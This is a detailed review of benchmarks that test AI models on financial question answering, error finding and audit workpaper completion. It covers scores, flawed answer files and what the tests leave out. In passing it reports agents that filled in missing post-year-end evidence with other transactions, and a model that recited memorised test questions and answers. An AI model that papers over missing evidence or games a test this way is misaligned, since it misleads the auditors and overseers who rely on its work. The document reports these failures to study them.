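| Zhu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Bad Genius* | GPT-5.4 agent | 366 filings | GPT-5.6 Sol | 73.2% |

GPT-5.4 is newer than GPT-5-mini but scored about 19 points lower, which shows how much the set-up and grading can matter. Its agent had to search more than four times as many filings, including many similar reports from other years. Grading was also stricter than in 2023, when human graders accepted valid answers that differed from the reference answer. GPT-5.6 Sol had only the model's answer and the reference answer, so it could not check the filing for other valid answers. Measuring how much each condition contributed would require a test that changes one at a time.

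The GPT-5.4 score averages five runs of each question and has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 67% to 79%. Neither paper tested the strongest models of late 2026, which would probably do at least as well under the same conditions.

Two other results are less well documented. *SLIDERS* (2026), a system that organises facts from documents into database tables, also used the 150 questions, with one filing for each. Wizwand, a website that collects scores, lists it at 89.3% on its page *Long-document Question Answering on FinanceBench (FB)*, compared with 82% for GPT-4.1 alone. The software vendor VectifyAI claims 98.7% for its Mafin 2.5 system, or 148 of the 150 questions, but warns that the reference answers may contain errors. If they do, a system that matches nearly all of them probably matches some wrong ones.

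The best systems score above 90% on the open questions, which leaves little room to distinguish between them, and newer tests use longer tasks. For example, *FrontierFinance* (Krumdick, Reddy and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on building complete financial models that took experts an average of 18 hours each. The experts scored 77.2% and GPT-5.4 scored 70.9%.

### Errors in the answer files and exposure of the questions

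The public files contain mistakes that can distort a score. Tesseract Academy compared the two files that store the release's reference answers. Of the 51 numerical answers it could compare, 15 differed by a factor of exactly 100, because one file gives a percentage, such as 1.9%, and the other gives the ratio, 0.019. Scoring software that reads the ratio as a percentage will mark correct answers wrong on a tenth of the open questions.

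The paper's documentation says the dataset's page numbers start at one, but Tesseract Academy located 187 of the evidence pages and found that the numbering starts at zero in every case. Amcor's balance sheet, listed as page 49, is therefore probably on the fiftieth page of the PDF. Anyone who tests a search system against these numbers without correcting them will count the right page as a miss. An audit firm can run into the same problem if its workpapers don't specify whether a citation uses the printed page number or the position in the PDF.

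These checks compared the files with each other and with the filings, but did not establish whether every answer is correct. Islam and colleagues acknowledge that some answers are open to dispute. For instance, whether a company is "capital-intensive" depends on which ratios and thresholds an analyst chooses.

Newer financial tests do not necessarily have fewer errors. In *finance ai benchmarks are misleading*, a writer who works for a competing AI company and publishes as theagenticanalyst reports errors in 2.2% of the published answers in one such test and problems with 12% of the public questions in another.

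As with FinQA and TAT-QA, models may also have seen the questions in training, because FinanceBench's open sample has been online with its answers since 2023. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) describes a model that answered a question from a public test and then wrote out the next questions in order, with the correct answers. That example is not from FinanceBench, but its open questions face the same risk.

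One way to check for this is to repeat the closed-book test, in which the model answers without any documents. GPT-4-Turbo got only 14 of the 150 questions right in 2023. A much higher score today would suggest that a model has memorized the questions or the filings, which are also public. Such memorization doesn't help with Marlow's ledgers and contracts, which have never been published.

Developers can also fit a system too closely to the open questions even if the model has never seen them. In *Bad Genius*, Zhu and colleagues let several automated methods rewrite the instructions and search tools around GPT-5.4, using 30 of the questions to choose the best version. One method raised the score on those 30 from 81% to 84%. On 45 other questions, the chosen version scored 67% and the original system 77%. A firm that adjusts its own search system should therefore set some test questions aside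 until it has finished.

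## Tests of finding errors in financial statements

FinQA, TAT-QA and FinanceBench treat the company's figures as correct. If a company's annual report gives total assets of $400 million, a model that answers "$400 million" is marked correct, even if the assets on the balance sheet add up to $405 million. An auditor has to notice the difference without being told which figures to compare. Most comparisons reveal no error, so the auditor also has to avoid flagging correct figures. Panda (2026), in *FinVerBench*, argues that answering questions about financial statements and verifying the statements are different tasks that need separate tests.

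In *FinRule-Bench* (Malarkkan, Gupta and colleagues, 2026), models did well when they received one accounting rule and had to decide whether a financial statement followed it. They did much worse when they had to work out which of several rules a statement broke, or find several violations at once.

### How XBRL exposes inconsistent figures

Each XBRL tag links a figure to an accounting concept, such as "Assets", a period and a unit. The standard dictionary of concepts is called a taxonomy. A filing also contains calculation relations, which specify the concepts that make up a total and whether to add or subtract each one. Here is a small example from Marlow:

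| Tag | Reported, $ millions | Role in the calculation |
|---|---|---|
| AssetsCurrent | 180 | Add |
| AssetsNoncurrent | 225 | Add |
| Assets | 400 | Total |

The parts add up to 405, so at least one of the three figures is wrong, but the relation cannot show which one. The mistake may be only in the tags, in which case the accounts investors read are correct.

The Data Quality Committee of XBRL US, a standards body, publishes rules that software can use to find such problems. Three of these rules matter most here.

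| Rule | What it checks | Violation at Marlow |
|---|---|---|
| Negative values | Whether a figure is negative when it should not be | Cost of sales of 320 entered as −320 |
| Dimensional cross-check | Whether a breakdown agrees with its total | Sales by region add up to 510, but total sales are 500 |
| Calculation check | Whether the parts agree with the total | The assets above |

A wrong sign can cause a large error. Marlow's gross profit is $180 million (500 − 320), but software that subtracts −320 gets $820 million.

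### FinAuditing's three tasks

In *FINAUDITING*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) built a benchmark from the committee's error messages. They collected 4,545 messages about 372 companies from 2020 to 2024, kept the nine most common error types and retrieved 218 filings. GPT-4o-mini turned the messages into questions and answers, and people checked half of them. The 1,102 questions average more than 33,000 tokens because each includes a whole section of a filing and the relevant part of the taxonomy.

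| Task | Questions | What the model has to do | Main score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic matching | 330 | List the concepts that the company used wrongly | Hit rate |
| Relationship extraction | 440 | Choose which of three errors affects a pair of concepts | Accuracy |
| Mathematical reasoning | 332 | Give the reported figure and the figure that the relations imply | Share with both figures right |

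In semantic matching, for example, a company might use the tag for "cash and cash equivalents" where only "cash" is allowed. The top-20 hit rate is the share of questions for which at least one of the first 20 concepts on the model's list is a real error.

The three relationship errors are a reversal, such as making total assets part of current assets; an inappropriate parent, such as putting inventory under liabilities; and an invalid combination, such as listing a product as a sales region. Every question contains an error, so the test doesn't measure whether a model can recognize a filing without errors.

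The results below are for some of the 13 models tested.

| Model | Parameters | Top-20 hit rate, wrong concepts | Accuracy, relationship errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Undisclosed | 9.1% | 91.8% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 671 billion | 12.4% | 82.7% |
| Qwen3-235B | 235 billion | 10.0% | 62.7% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 72 billion | 8.5% | 67.5% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 70 billion | 5.2% | 28.9% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 27 billion | 10.3% | 45.9% |
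| Gemma-3-12B | 12 billion | 10.3% | 28.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 8 billion | 6.1% | 30.5% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 3 billion | 4.5% | 17.7% |

Model size made little difference in finding wrong concepts, since the 12-billion-parameter Gemma did slightly better than GPT-4o. Size helped more in classifying relationship errors, although Llama-3.3-70B did no better than choosing at random among three answers.

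On the numerical task, the best score was 13.9%, from Fin-o1-14B, a 14-billion-parameter model fine-tuned for finance. Scores on this task reflect formatting as well as reasoning: about 71% of Fin-o1-14B's answers were not in the required format, and only 9% failed because of the calculation. Wang, Wang and colleagues limited every answer to 512 tokens, which probably cut off models that reason at length before answering. This limit may also explain why Fin-o1-14B and Qwen3-32B scored zero on both of the other tasks.

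Some of the questions were also impossible to answer. Beskorovainyi (2026), in *How Much of a Calculation-Error Rate Is Not Arithmetic*, examined 332 practice cases from the numerical task and found that 132 did not contain the figure in question because the filing had been cut short. At most 200 of the cases, or 60%, could be answered.

### Later runs of the numerical task

These models are now old, and later tests with complete filings produced very different results. For *AUDITFLOW*, Wang, Ai and colleagues (2026) collected 1,000 new violations of the three rules from filings dated 2021 to 2026. They gave models software tools that look up tagged figures, follow the calculation relations and apply the rules.

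| System | Both figures right |
|---|---|
| Three agents using Claude Sonnet 4.6, with the tools | 87.7% |
| The rule checks alone, with no language model | 86.7% |
| One agent using Claude Sonnet 4.6, with the tools | 68.6% |
| The method from *Herculean*, using Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 65.9% |

The three-agent system corrected 11 of the rule checks' mistakes and introduced one of its own, so the language model added very little. When Wang, Ai and colleagues removed the rule checks in a smaller test of 300 cases, the score fell from 88.7% to 62.0% with Sonnet and from 83.3% to 23.3% with GPT-6.1 Sol. *Herculean* (2026), another benchmark of financial agents, has 67 audit cases rebuilt from raw filings.

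Stronger models can do much of this work without special tools. On 100 cases chosen for their difficulty, a coding agent using Claude Opus 5.5 got 83 right without the tools and 91 with them. An agent using GPT-6 Astra got 85 right without them and 93 with them.

A 2026 contest, the FinReason Cup, used the same task with 680 new cases. The two winners scored 97.8%. Beskorovainyi entered an ordinary program with no language model, which scored 95.3% and took 1.4 seconds on a set of 680 cases. Most of the top entries' errors were not arithmetic. For the negative-values rule, the second answer appears always to be the first with its sign reversed. If so, at least 11 of one winner's 12 "calculation errors" came from choosing the wrong figure or method.

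An audit firm that wants to check tagged figures therefore has good reason to start with ordinary software. Neither of these later tests covers wrong concepts, so the hit rates of 9% and 12% don't reliably show how well current models can find them.

### Comparing statements with transactions

Many errors leave the arithmetic in financial statements correct. Marlow recorded $700,000 of sales too early, but its revenue, profit and receivables could still be consistent with one another. To find an error like this, an auditor has to compare the accounts with the underlying transactions.

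Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Automating Financial Statement Audits with Large Language Models*, tested how well language models find errors, using 371 financial statements from S&P 500 companies. Real ledgers are confidential, so they had GPT-4 invent transactions that add up to the figures in each statement. GPT-4 then inserted errors by deleting a row, changing a number, adding a plausible row or moving a row to the wrong category. This produced 1,484 statements with one error and 371 with several.

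The table gives GPT-4's results on random samples of 150.

| Stage | One error | Several errors |
|---|---|---|
| Recognised that the statement was wrong | 100% | 100% |
| Named the type of error | 89.9% | 75.2% |
| Found the row | 73.7% | 58.7% |
| Right accounting standard ranked first | 26.2% | 19.3% |
| Right accounting standard in the top five | 51.5% | 39.6% |
| Passed every stage | 4.1% | 3.0% |

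GPT-4 and the older GPT-3.5 Turbo also accepted all the correct statements. A single mismatch shows that a statement is wrong, but explaining the error takes more work. If Marlow's current assets are $3 million lower than its transactions imply, somebody may have left out a row, typed a wrong amount or put an item in the wrong category. Citing the right standard also requires accounting knowledge that is not in the tables. Search software supplied the standards, so some of the citation failures may have been caused by the search rather than the model.

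If the stages were independent, GPT-4 would identify the error type, find the row and rank the right standard first about 17% of the time (0.899 × 0.737 × 0.262). The overall score is even lower, partly because the corrected table had to match the reference almost word for word.

The perfect detection scores are less impressive than they look, because GPT-4 invented the transactions by following a sample that lists each one under the row it supports, with the sum written out. Marlow's auditors would have to sort thousands of ledger entries before they could compare a row with its transactions. Huang and colleagues test workpaper preparation, which also involves deciding what evidence to use.

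Models newer than GPT-4 can also have trouble finding errors. *Are Large Language Models Reliable Reviewers?* (2026) tested models including GPT-4o and Qwen3-14B on more than 900 financial documents from 2025. They struggled, especially with complex cases, although fine-tuning substantially improved the weaker models.

### False alarms on correct statements

Newer models can do much worse than GPT-4 on correct statements when they have no transactions to compare against. Panda took simplified statements from 43 large companies and changed one figure at a time. The main test had 43 correct statements and 62 with a visible error.

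Nine of the 14 models wrongly flagged at least 95% of the correct statements. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 found all 62 errors but also flagged all 43 correct statements, as a program that flags everything would. The older Claude Sonnet 4 found all 62 errors and flagged none of the correct statements.

In most of the false alarms that Panda examined, the arithmetic was correct. GPT-4.1 added Cisco's cash, receivables and inventory to get $18.2 billion, then reported an error because total current assets were $35.0 billion. The difference was other current assets, which the simplified statement left out. Of GPT-4.1's 41 false alarms, 39 involved a real difference that was not an error. The instructions probably contributed, because they listed simplified sums for the models to check. Different instructions might produce fewer false alarms, so these results do not establish a general ranking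 of the models.

Claude Sonnet 4's perfect score also depended on how the altered figures were formatted. Some had decimals, such as 534.66, in a statement otherwise given in whole millions. When Panda rounded them, the model found only 79% of the errors but still raised no false alarms.

Ordinary software has the same trade-off. When Panda's program checked 15 relationships that always held in the correct statements, it found about half of the 62 errors and raised no false alarms. A version that checked 30 relationships caught every error but also flagged every correct statement.

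### Judging fraudulent misstatements

Fraud is harder to detect because someone has usually tried to make the accounts look consistent. *AuditFraudBench* (Liu, He and colleagues, 2026) uses 84 cases in which the SEC took action over a company's accounting. It combines the SEC's findings with the original filings and, where available, the corrected ones.

In the first task, the model receives original and corrected figures and decides whether management's explanation for a change in performance is misleading. In the second, it judges a passage from the original report. In the third, it reads a description of the misconduct and chooses one of five categories, such as revenue timing or delayed expenses. Marlow's early sales would fall under revenue timing if they were deliberate.

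| Task | Items | GPT-5.5 | Best model | Always giving the most common answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge management's explanation | 34 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Judge a passage | 294 | 4.1% | 24.5% | 100% |
| Classify the misconduct | 295 | 52.2% | 52.2% | 37.3% |

The first two scores are hard to interpret because, as the last column shows, every explanation and passage is misleading. A program that always answers "misleading" would get all of them right. The benchmark therefore cannot measure how often a model would wrongly label an honest company's text as misleading.

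The low scores on passages are also unsurprising, because the model sees only the passage. If Marlow wrote that sales grew because of strong demand, even an experienced auditor could not tell without the shipping records that some of the pumps left the warehouse in January. GPT-5.5 flagged only 12 of the 294 passages, but flagging many more on so little evidence might be worse in practice.

The classification results are more informative. GPT-5.5 classified about half the cases correctly, even though it had a description of what the company did. Some cases fit more than one category, and the annotators had to choose the main one, so the categories themselves may account for part of the difficulty.

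### Checking disclosures against IFRS and German law

Auditors also check whether the notes to the accounts disclose everything the rules require. Berger, Hillebrand and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Automated Regulatory Compliance Verification in Financial Auditing with Large Language Models*, tested language models on this task with PwC Germany. The version now online dates from July 2025, but the experiments are from 2023 and use GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2.

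The model received passages from a company's report for each requirement and decided whether they complied with it. One set had 100 requirements from the International Financial Reporting Standards (IFRS), and the other had 120 from the German Commercial Code (HGB). PwC auditors supplied the correct answers.

GPT-4 did best on the German set, scoring 75.6% overall under its best instructions, compared with 49.2% for the best Llama 2 result. No model properly handled the answer "unclear", which was correct for 23 of the 120 German requirements. Auditors need that answer when the passages do not contain enough information.

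PwC most wanted to avoid accepting passages that did not comply with IFRS. Berger and colleagues therefore highlighted the largest Llama 2 model, which flagged 96.3% of the non-compliant passages (its recall). Of the passages it flagged, 80.2% were non-compliant (its precision). Its F1 score, which combines the two measures, was 87.5%.

These percentages mean that the model flagged 96 of the 100 passages, 77 of them correctly, and missed three that had failed. Because about 80 of the passages had failed, flagging all 100 would give an F1 of about 89%, slightly better than the model's. The model scored high mostly because it answered "no" for nearly every passage, including about 19 of the 20 or so that had passed.

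### False alarms and missed errors when errors are rare

In a real audit, most disclosures are likely to comply, which makes false alarms far more common. Suppose Marlow has broken ten of the 1,000 requirements that apply to its accounts. The table compares Llama 2's approximate rates with two settings of a hypothetical better model. The strict setting flags 90% of the broken requirements and 5% of the others, while the lenient setting flags 60% and 0.5%, respectively.

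| | Broken requirements found | Missed | False alarms | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2's rates | About 10 | Fewer than 1 | About 940 | 1% |
| Strict setting | 9 | 1 | About 50 | 15% |
| Lenient setting | 6 | 4 | About 5 | 55% |

If *b* is the share of requirements that are broken, *r* the share of those that the model flags, and *f* the share of sound ones it flags by mistake, then

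share of flags that are right = *b* × *r* ÷ (*b* × *r* + (1 − *b*) × *f*)

In a test where half the requirements were broken, 95% of the strict setting's flags would be right. At Marlow, only 15% are right, although the model is no worse at distinguishing broken requirements from sound ones. A firm that tests a tool on a collection with many errors could badly underestimate how much work its false flags will create.

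The strict setting may still be the better choice, because a false alarm takes up an auditor's time, while a missed error can remain in the published accounts. If checking each false alarm costs $50, the strict setting adds about $2,250 of work at Marlow and finds three more broken requirements. The extra work is worthwhile if missing a broken requirement would cost more than $750 on average.

This calculation assumes that auditors check every flag carefully. After dozens of false alarms, they may start dismissing flags too quickly and overlook a real error. Some missed errors also do more harm than others. Failing to disclose a breached loan condition could mislead Marlow's lenders and investors, while leaving a minor lease out of a note might not matter to anyone. A firm could therefore use the strict setting for loan conditions and the lenient one for minor disclosures.

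## FinancialAuditBench, which tests the completion of audit workpapers

Auditors spend much of their time choosing evidence, carrying out planned tests and writing up the results. Huang and colleagues published FinancialAuditBench in September 2026 to test whether agents can do this work. In 45 tasks, the agent starts with a folder of files and a blank workpaper to complete. It has to find the relevant figures itself, whereas tasks that only involve finding a misstatement provide them. In another 45 review tasks, the agent corrects a workpaper that another agent has filled in.

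### Six invented companies

The workpapers come from audits of six invented companies in two industries. Each company has about 179 files, including a materiality memo, ledgers, shipping logs and loan confirmations. The workpapers cover eight areas. The published averages imply that accounts payable has three workpapers and every other area has six, apparently one per company.

Real audit files are confidential, so Huang and colleagues took only statistics from past audits, with authorisation. These included financial ratios and the mix of year-end adjustments, of which half were for depreciation and a quarter for tax. They added random noise to each statistic using differential privacy, a method that limits what anyone can learn about a single audit. Even in the worst case, including or leaving out one audit can change the probability of any published result by a factor of at most about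 38, apart from a very small allowance, which is a fairly loose limit. A program then generated the companies' files from the noisy statistics and from rules based on auditors' advice. Audit experts spent more than 1,100 hours on development and review.

Huang and colleagues thank Modus Audit for its support, and Pulse 2.0's *Modus* lists two of them, Arush Jain and Pranav Pillai, among the company's founders. Axios (2026) reported that Modus buys majority stakes in advisory businesses affiliated with accounting firms and had raised $85 million. Modus also develops audit software, so it gains if people believe that agents can do audit work under professional supervision, which is close to the paper's conclusion. Huang and colleagues have released all the tasks and the grading code, so others can check the scores.

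### Partial credit, strict passes and repeated runs

Licensed auditors wrote and revised a rubric for each workpaper, averaging about ten checks. A check might test whether a certain invoice appears with the right amount, or whether the conclusion is correct. Software looks up the relevant cells and compares them with the expected values. If a table has several valid layouts that software cannot easily handle, the language model GPT-5.6 Luna grades it.

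Partial credit is the share of checks that an agent meets, and the strict pass rate is the share of attempts that meet every check. If an agent meets nine of ten checks on Marlow's receivables workpaper, it gets 90% partial credit but fails the strict test, whether its error is a wrong date or a wrong conclusion.

Each agent attempted each workpaper eight times. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of *k* attempts passes, and pass^k is the chance that all of them do. *τ-bench* (2024), a test of customer-service agents, introduced pass^k as a measure of reliability. If *c* of *n* attempts at a task pass, the estimates for that task are

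pass^k = C(*c*, *k*) ÷ C(*n*, *k*)

pass@k = 1 − C(*n* − *c*, *k*) ÷ C(*n*, *k*)

where C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* items from *a*. The benchmark's score is the average over all tasks.

Suppose an agent passes six of its eight attempts at one workpaper. The eight attempts form 28 possible pairs. Both attempts pass in 15 of these pairs, so pass^2 is 54%. At least one passes in 27 of them, so pass@2 is 96%. Pass^8 is the share of workpapers that the agent got right on all eight attempts.

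*On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) treats pass@k as an upper bound on success and pass^k as a lower bound on consistent performance. A high pass@k is useful to a programmer because automatic tests will identify the attempt that works, but an auditor has no such test for a workpaper and would have to check the evidence to find the right attempt.

### Scores for the eleven models

| Model | Partial credit | Strict pass | pass^8 | pass@8 | Cost per attempt | Minutes |
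|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 95.84% | 69.17% | 44% | 87% | $3.30 | 11.2 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 94.81% | 65.83% | 31% | 82% | $6.49 | 13.0 |
| Grok 4.6 | 91.12% | 47.22% | 18% | 64% | $1.62 | 12.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 89.41% | 44.17% | 18% | 64% | $0.91 | 3.8 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 90.95% | 43.61% | 13% | 76% | $2.96 | 8.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 88.66% | 40.28% | 7% | 64% | $0.40 | 2.1 |
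| Muse Spark 1.3 | 89.62% | 39.44% | 13% | 67% | $1.87 | 6.6 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 88.31% | 33.06% | 2% | 60% | $0.14 | 16.1 |
| GLM-5.2 | 87.56% | 29.44% | 16% | 58% | $0.63 | 12.5 |
| Kimi K3 | 86.01% | 28.89% | 0% | 58% | $0.63 | 9.4 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 87.88% | 27.50% | 18% | 44% | $1.80 | 18.5 |

Partial-credit scores make the models look much more similar than they are. Claude Opus 5.5 scored less than ten points higher than Kimi K3 on partial credit, but it completed more than twice as many workpapers without an error.

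The models' ranking also depends on how long each one reasons before it acts. Users can adjust this reasoning effort, and Huang and colleagues set it to medium for every model except GLM-5.2, which ran on high. They then tested GPT-6 Astra at five settings.

| GPT-6 Astra's effort | Strict pass | Cost per attempt | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 23.61% | $1.32 | 3.1 |
| Medium | 43.61% | $2.96 | 8.0 |
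| High | 55.00% | $3.97 | 9.6 |
| Extra high | 59.44% | $4.49 | 11.0 |
| Maximum | 71.11% | $8.27 | 24.9 |

At maximum effort, Astra passed slightly more often than Opus 5.5 at medium effort. Opus might also improve with more effort, so the main table doesn't reliably show which model is best. An extra five dollars per workpaper is very little compared with the cost of an auditor's time, so it makes sense for audit firms to test the higher settings.

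Forty-five workpapers is a small sample, and Opus's results vary enough between them that its 69% score has a margin of error of roughly ten points either way. Running each workpaper eight times does little to reduce that margin. The three-point gap between Opus and Fable could easily be due to chance.

Three of the models are open-weight. Huang and colleagues list GLM-5.2 as closed, but its developer's page, *GLM 5*, links to the weights. GLM-5.2 has 744 billion parameters, which makes it far too large for one workstation, and no model in the benchmark is known to be small enough to run on one.

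### Why failures cluster in particular workpapers

Claude Opus 5.5 met 95.84% of the checks but passed only 69.17% of its attempts. A gap of about this size is expected when a pass requires meeting every check. If every workpaper had ten checks and Opus met each one independently 95.84% of the time, it would pass 0.9584^10, or about 65%, of its attempts.

The same kind of calculation is far off for repeated attempts. If each attempt had an independent 69.17% chance of passing, Opus would pass all eight attempts on about 5% of the 45 workpapers (0.6917^8), or two or three of them. It actually passed all eight on 20 (44.44%). It also failed all eight on six, though independent attempts would almost never produce even one such workpaper. On the other 19, it passed about 59% of its attempts.

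Some workpapers are therefore consistently easy for the model and others consistently hard. Much of the difference comes from the area of the audit, as the averages for all eleven models show.

| Area | Partial credit | Strict pass | Median agent time | Estimated auditor time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Journal-entry completeness | 99% | 94.5% | 7 min | 2–4 hours |
| Accounts payable | 96% | 68.2% | 9 min | 4–6 hours |
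| Cash | 95% | 56.1% | 8 min | 3–5 hours |
| Fixed assets | 93% | 54.2% | 8 min | 2–4 hours |
| Debt | 95% | 52.1% | 8 min | 3–5 hours |
| Journal-entry risk testing | 86% | 16.9% | 12 min | 6–10 hours |
| Revenue | 78% | 7.6% | 10 min | 8–12 hours |
| Accounts receivable | 83% | 4.2% | 12 min | 6–10 hours |

A typical test of journal-entry completeness adds the year's entries to the opening balances and checks whether the total matches the closing balances. The files are known in advance, and the result is either a match or a mismatch. The six workpapers that GPT-6 Astra got right in all eight attempts were the six from this area. Testing revenue or receivables instead requires tracing individual sales through invoices, shipping records and payments, which may be incomplete or inconsistent.

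The pass rate for receivables is lower than independent errors would explain. A model with an independent 83% chance of meeting each of ten checks would meet all ten about 15% of the time, but the models' pass rate was 4%. Nearly every receivables workpaper may contain one or two items that most models miss, or the rubrics in this area may be longer than average.

The clustering can help a firm decide what to certify. An average of 69% would be a bad reason to use Opus on everything or to reject it altogether. Marlow's auditors might reasonably let an agent prepare the journal-entry completeness workpaper, which they would then check lightly. They would do much more of the revenue work themselves, because revenue is among the areas where the models do worst and the auditors had already identified it as a high risk.

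Clustering also limits how much a firm can gain by running an agent twice and comparing the results. For Opus, both attempts would pass about 60% of the time, only one would pass 19% of the time, and neither would pass 21% of the time. Comparing the results would probably draw attention to the cases where only one passed. But if both attempts made the same mistake, the workpapers would match and the auditor might trust them more.

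### Four recurring errors

Auditors compared some of the agents' workpapers with reference versions and repeated a few of the procedures. They identified four types of error, which can overlap, but did not count how often each occurred.

Agents often failed to trace the effects of a change. In one case, an agent added numbers to a table, and the column total wrongly included them. At Marlow, an agent might add a row to the list of receivables showing that $4 million of the $60 million is overdue. If the formula at the bottom includes the new row, the total becomes $64 million, even though every figure above it is right.

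They also stopped searching too soon. One agent needed shipping details and opened a schedule for checking sales near year end. The schedule did not have them, so the agent concluded they were unavailable, although the full shipping log contained them. An agent that made the same mistake at Marlow could miss the pumps that left in January.

A more serious problem is that some agents used client-made documents where the auditor needs evidence from outside the company. They vouched receivables to the client's own cash receipts report, even though the folder also contained a bank statement. A Marlow employee who had invented a customer's debt could also add a false payment to that report. The amounts would match and the workpaper would look complete, but both records would have come from the client. It is much harder to put a false entry on a statement that comes from the bank.

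Finally, agents tended to fill in items they should have left open. Auditors look at events after the year end because these can reveal problems in the accounts. For example, a customer that still has not paid in February may not be able to pay at all. When the files for the later period were missing, some agents documented transactions from the year under audit instead. This is probably the most dangerous of the four errors, because it hides from the reviewer that records are missing.

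Better arithmetic would not fix most of these mistakes. In *DeepFinance*, Sonwalkar (2026) similarly found that the strongest models often calculated correctly from the wrong inputs or found important evidence without acting on it in private equity and investment banking tasks. In monthly bookkeeping, Mercor's *Introducing new APEX-Accounting benchmark, built with Ramp* attributes about seven in ten failures of the top three models to reasoning. For example, a model might notice a discrepancy early and then leave it out of its final journal entry.

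### One model reviewing another's work

For the review tasks, Huang and colleagues took one completed attempt at each of the 45 workpapers, from a randomly chosen model. Ten models then received the same workpapers and supporting files and were told to correct errors and preserve correct work. Each model reviewed each workpaper once. Before review, 13 of the 45 workpapers (28.89%) passed every check.

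| Reviewing model | Strict pass after review | Strict pass when starting from a blank workpaper |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 62.22% | 69.17% |
| Grok 4.6 | 46.67% | 47.22% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 42.22% | 40.28% |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 42.22% | 39.44% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 37.78% | 33.06% |
| GLM-5.2 | 37.78% | 29.44% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35.56% | 44.17% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 33.33% | 43.61% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 33.33% | 27.50% |
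| Kimi K3 | 33.33% | 28.89% |

Every model's review raised the average score. Opus did best, raising partial credit from 87.34% to 94.57%, which cut the share of failed checks by more than half. But 17 of the 45 workpapers still contained an error after its review, and some workpapers scored lower after the models reviewed them.

The last column shows that the four models that were best at completing workpapers all did worse when they corrected someone else's than when they started from scratch, while the other six did slightly better. A model may accept mistakes in a finished workpaper that it would not have made itself, as a human reviewer might. The differences are small, and one workpaper is worth 2.2 percentage points, so a larger test is needed to check whether the pattern holds.

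The results are still more encouraging than those of Guo and colleagues, whose small models sometimes lowered accuracy when they checked their own answers. The reviewing models in FinancialAuditBench were stronger, had all the source files and were usually checking another model's work. The experiment did not test the effects of these differences separately. Using a different model may help, because Mercor's *The AI Productivity Index for Accounting* reports that even the top model fails bookkeeping tasks that lower-ranked ones solve. A firm could use a model's review to correct a workpaper before a senior auditor reads it, but the auditor would still have to look for what both models missed.

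### Working through a screen

The agents in the main test worked from a command line. Many audit firms use software that an agent can operate only through the screen, so Huang and colleagues also had ChatGPT, using GPT-6 Astra, complete eight workpapers for one company, mostly with a mouse and keyboard.

The screen-based ChatGPT agent passed four of the eight workpapers (50.00%) and earned 92.84% partial credit. The command-line agent with the same model had a pass rate of 54.69% and earned 93.58% partial credit on the same eight. Their accuracy was similar, although eight workpapers are too few to be sure. They differed more in time, as the screen-based agent took 283 minutes and the command-line agent took 65. ChatGPT also left document windows open after using them, which made its work hard to follow.

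### Auditor times and the missing human pass rate

The auditors' estimated times range from two to twelve hours per workpaper, while median agent times range from seven to twelve minutes. The estimates draw on the time auditors spent completing benchmark workpapers without AI or automation. They exclude senior review, any corrections that follow it, and time spent waiting for the client or outside confirmations.

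An agent's errors would add the most time during review and correction. Suppose an auditor would need ten hours to complete Marlow's revenue workpaper, and an agent produces one in ten minutes. If someone then spends six hours checking and correcting it, the firm saves about four hours. If an agent's receivables workpaper had several hidden errors, the firm might save no time.

Huang and colleagues do not report how often auditors passed the same checks. People completed only a limited number of the workpapers, and their levels of experience varied. Without a human pass rate, the benchmark cannot show whether 69% is better or worse than a junior auditor would do.

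A related study suggests that people might not score very high. Barton (2026), in *Human Baselines for Benchmarks*, gave four month-end accounting tasks to 12 licensed accountants with an average of five and a half years' experience. Without AI, they scored about 37% on average. Claude Opus 5 scored 100% in all 20 attempts. The tasks were simplified, but one overlooked number could greatly lower the score, and the accountants couldn't ask colleagues and didn't already know the company. The people who wrote the tasks had expected a junior accountant to score only 30%. Barton works for Mercor, which sells data for training and testing AI. Because these were bookkeeping tasks, the 37% is not an estimate of how auditors would score on FinancialAuditBench, but it is a good reason not to assume that they would score 100%.

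Scores can also vary greatly with task design. *APEX-Accounting* (Benchek, Bennett and colleagues, 2026) used the full versions of such bookkeeping tasks and ran nine models eight times on each of 160 tasks. The best pass^8 was 2.6%, and the best pass@8 was 21.5%. Its rubrics were longer, averaging 13.7 checks, and the agents had to work out the method themselves, whereas FinancialAuditBench's workpapers set out the procedures to follow. Some of the models were also older. In late November, the top score on a revised set of 100 tasks was 71.5% of the checks, up from 56.4% in the original test.

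### What the scores leave out

FinancialAuditBench covers work that an audit firm would normally give to junior staff. The risks have already been assessed, materiality set and the procedures chosen. The agent cannot ask the client about a strange invoice or request a missing file, though an auditor may spend weeks doing both. A good score therefore does not show that an agent could plan an audit, question a manager or decide whether the evidence as a whole supports the opinion.

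Six companies in two industries are also a narrow sample. A bank or an insurer has very different accounts. Huang and colleagues recognise that real client data can be less complete, less consistent and worse organised than theirs. The generated files contain some flaws, such as entries in the wrong account, but the rubrics skip the affected parts of a workpaper so that agents do not unfairly lose marks for mistakes in the data. As a result, the scoring leaves out some of the situations in which an auditor's judgment matters most.

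The checks cover only selected cells. A workpaper can pass all ten and still contain an error elsewhere, so the strict pass rate may be too high. Grading mistakes can also make it too low, and even a small error rate has a large effect. Benchek and colleagues compared their grading model with a panel of three experts and found that it wrongly failed 21 of the 820 checks that the experts had passed, or 2.6%. At that rate, a perfect workpaper with ten model-graded checks would pass only about 77% of the time. The effect in FinancialAuditBench should be smaller, because software grades the cells it can find.

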